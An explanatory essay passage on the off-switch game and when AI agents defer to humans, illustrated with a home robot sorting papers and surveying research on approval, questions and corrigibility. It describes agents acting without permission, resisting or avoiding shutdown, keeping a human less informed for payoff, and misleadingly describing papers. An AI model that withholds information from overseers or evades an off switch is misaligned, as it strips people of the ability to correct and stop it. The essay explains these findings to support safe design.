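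Reading faces eases this limit more than the others. Glancing at a person's face demands less of them than asking a question, so the robot can check more small actions. It doesn't help much with long plans, because a frown at a ten-step plan doesn't show which step is wrong. Freedman and Gleave also found some reassurance in the fact that agents that didn't shut down usually paused or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected.

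Waiting may also be a greater disadvantage when several agents are involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still do so together. They may not if each expects the others to act first. Glancing at a person takes less time than asking a question, which would reduce the pressure to act first but not remove it.

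### Rules for when to ask

Recent models treat asking as a choice that carries a penalty. *PACT* (2026), on robots that help people with household tasks, tests a method in which the robot asks when its estimated probability of needing to ask exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. If the home robot's penalty is 0.4 for asking a question and 4 for losing a contract, the threshold is 10%.

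This rule assumes that the answer will prevent the error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a more careful rule, under which the agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus any loss from asking. A very unsure agent may then still have no reason to consult someone equally unsure, or to glance at an owner who has never seen the papers before. Deferring is also usually most valuable before the agent commits to anything.

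Wang and colleagues add the option of searching for the answer. In their model of a single task, the best policy sets two limits on failed searches. The agent asks when it reaches the first limit, and if the person is unavailable, it may keep searching until it reaches the second. In one example, it stops after five failed searches. The home robot could similarly ask about a stack and keep turning pages while its owner finishes a phone call.

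Agents may not follow their own judgment about when to ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model tested was less likely to stop and ask when acting than when only judging a proposed action.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side some private information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

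| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the AI always waits, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the optimal policy, the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the user still allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. The AI therefore sometimes acts without permission even though the user is rational and they both want the same thing.

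If the AI can tell the user everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. In this example, the user would allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average payoff of 2. But in some games, letting the AI send only a limited message, or giving the human better information, makes the AI defer less. In one variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the user better information raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI then waits for only one type of code instead of both.

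Information from the person to the AI has a more worrying effect. If the human can communicate everything they have seen, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers. If a face reader revealed everything a user knew, the user's permission would add nothing to the payoff, and the AI would have no reason within the game to ask for it. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, so an AI that maximises it by avoiding shutdown can still be a problem.

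They also consider a human who learns nothing from the AI's choice to ask. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, so the AI may gain by keeping them less informed. A robot that puts a flyer on top of each stack also controls what its owner sees, although its motive is different.

### An assistance game with real players

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, often with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to the blocks adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

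A standard learning method barely helped, partly because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and uses those predictions to plan. Its assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179.

Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how the higher-rated assistant learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the rest.

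Breaking a block is a much clearer signal than a frown, because it shows exactly what is wrong. The assistant managed without reading faces. But a Minecraft player can always break a misplaced block, and correcting a mistake afterward isn't possible for an owner whose contract has been shredded. The study measured helpfulness and didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models this way. The model would help a simulated user with a task the model isn't told in advance, and another model would judge the result against the true task description. Fooling the user wouldn't earn a reward, so the model would have less reason to deceive and more reason to ask questions. But for this to work, the simulated user would have to react much as real people do.

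### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

An agent that is sure of its goal has nothing to gain by waiting for a person who might be wrong. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that real agents mostly treat their goals as settled. If so, the incentive to defer in the off-switch game will seldom apply to them, and designers will need another way to get them to defer.

Wängberg and colleagues list several ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. A designer could make the agent indifferent to shutdown, prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer being off. An agent that prefers being off could do less damage, but it would also be less useful. *The Veto Variable* discusses another way, in which developers reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown.

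*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Because the task comes last, no amount of tidying can justify ignoring a command to stop. The paper proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied.

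A home robot with these priorities would have a reason not to call a stack of papers "just old flyers" when it had seen a contract in it. It could still use its owner's facial expression as evidence about the task, but it would have to obey a spoken "stop" even if the owner was smiling. Designers would still have to decide whose commands count, since visitors can also say "stop".

### Glance, question, approval and off switch

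The home robot's owner could influence it in four ways. The robot could glance at the owner's face or ask a question. Its designers could also require it to get the owner's approval before certain actions, or provide an off switch that the owner can use at any time.

| Channel | Cost to the owner | What the robot learns | Who decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | Low, if the owner is already watching | A hint about how the owner feels | The robot | Someone fakes alarm or arranges calm |
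| Question | The owner has to listen and answer | What the owner wants, and often why | The robot, unless it must follow the answer | The robot describes the papers misleadingly, or the wrong person answers |
| Required approval | The owner has to answer every time | Yes or no to a particular action | The owner | The owner approves out of habit or after a misleading description |
| Off switch | None until needed, but someone has to watch | That someone wants it to stop, but rarely why | Whoever uses the switch, if they are in time | Anyone nearby can halt the work, or the robot avoids the switch |

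Waiting in the off-switch game is closer to required approval than to a physical off switch, because the robot announces its plan and does nothing until the human replies. With a physical switch, the robot carries on unless someone stops it. For the stack with a 10% chance of harm, discarding without a check is worth 0.5. A switch that the owner presses in time for half of the harmful stacks, and never for harmless ones, would raise this to 0.7, but it adds nothing if the owner is out of the room. A glance gives 0.73 and an informed approval gives 0.9, before subtracting the burden of each check.

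Required approval can also catch mistakes that the robot makes confidently. The robot in the earlier example missorts 20 of 100 stacks but doubts only five of those 20, so if it glances or asks only when in doubt, it can save only those five. Requiring approval for every stack could save all 20, but the owner would have to check 100 stacks and would probably start saying yes without looking. Requiring approval only for shredding and other irreversible actions would mean fewer requests.

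The two channels that give the owner control are also easier to protect from other people. A robot can require a password before it accepts approval, which it can't do with a smile. Designers should still leave the off switch open to everyone, even though a child may press it for no reason, because a guest who sees the robot shredding a passport should be able to stop it without an account.
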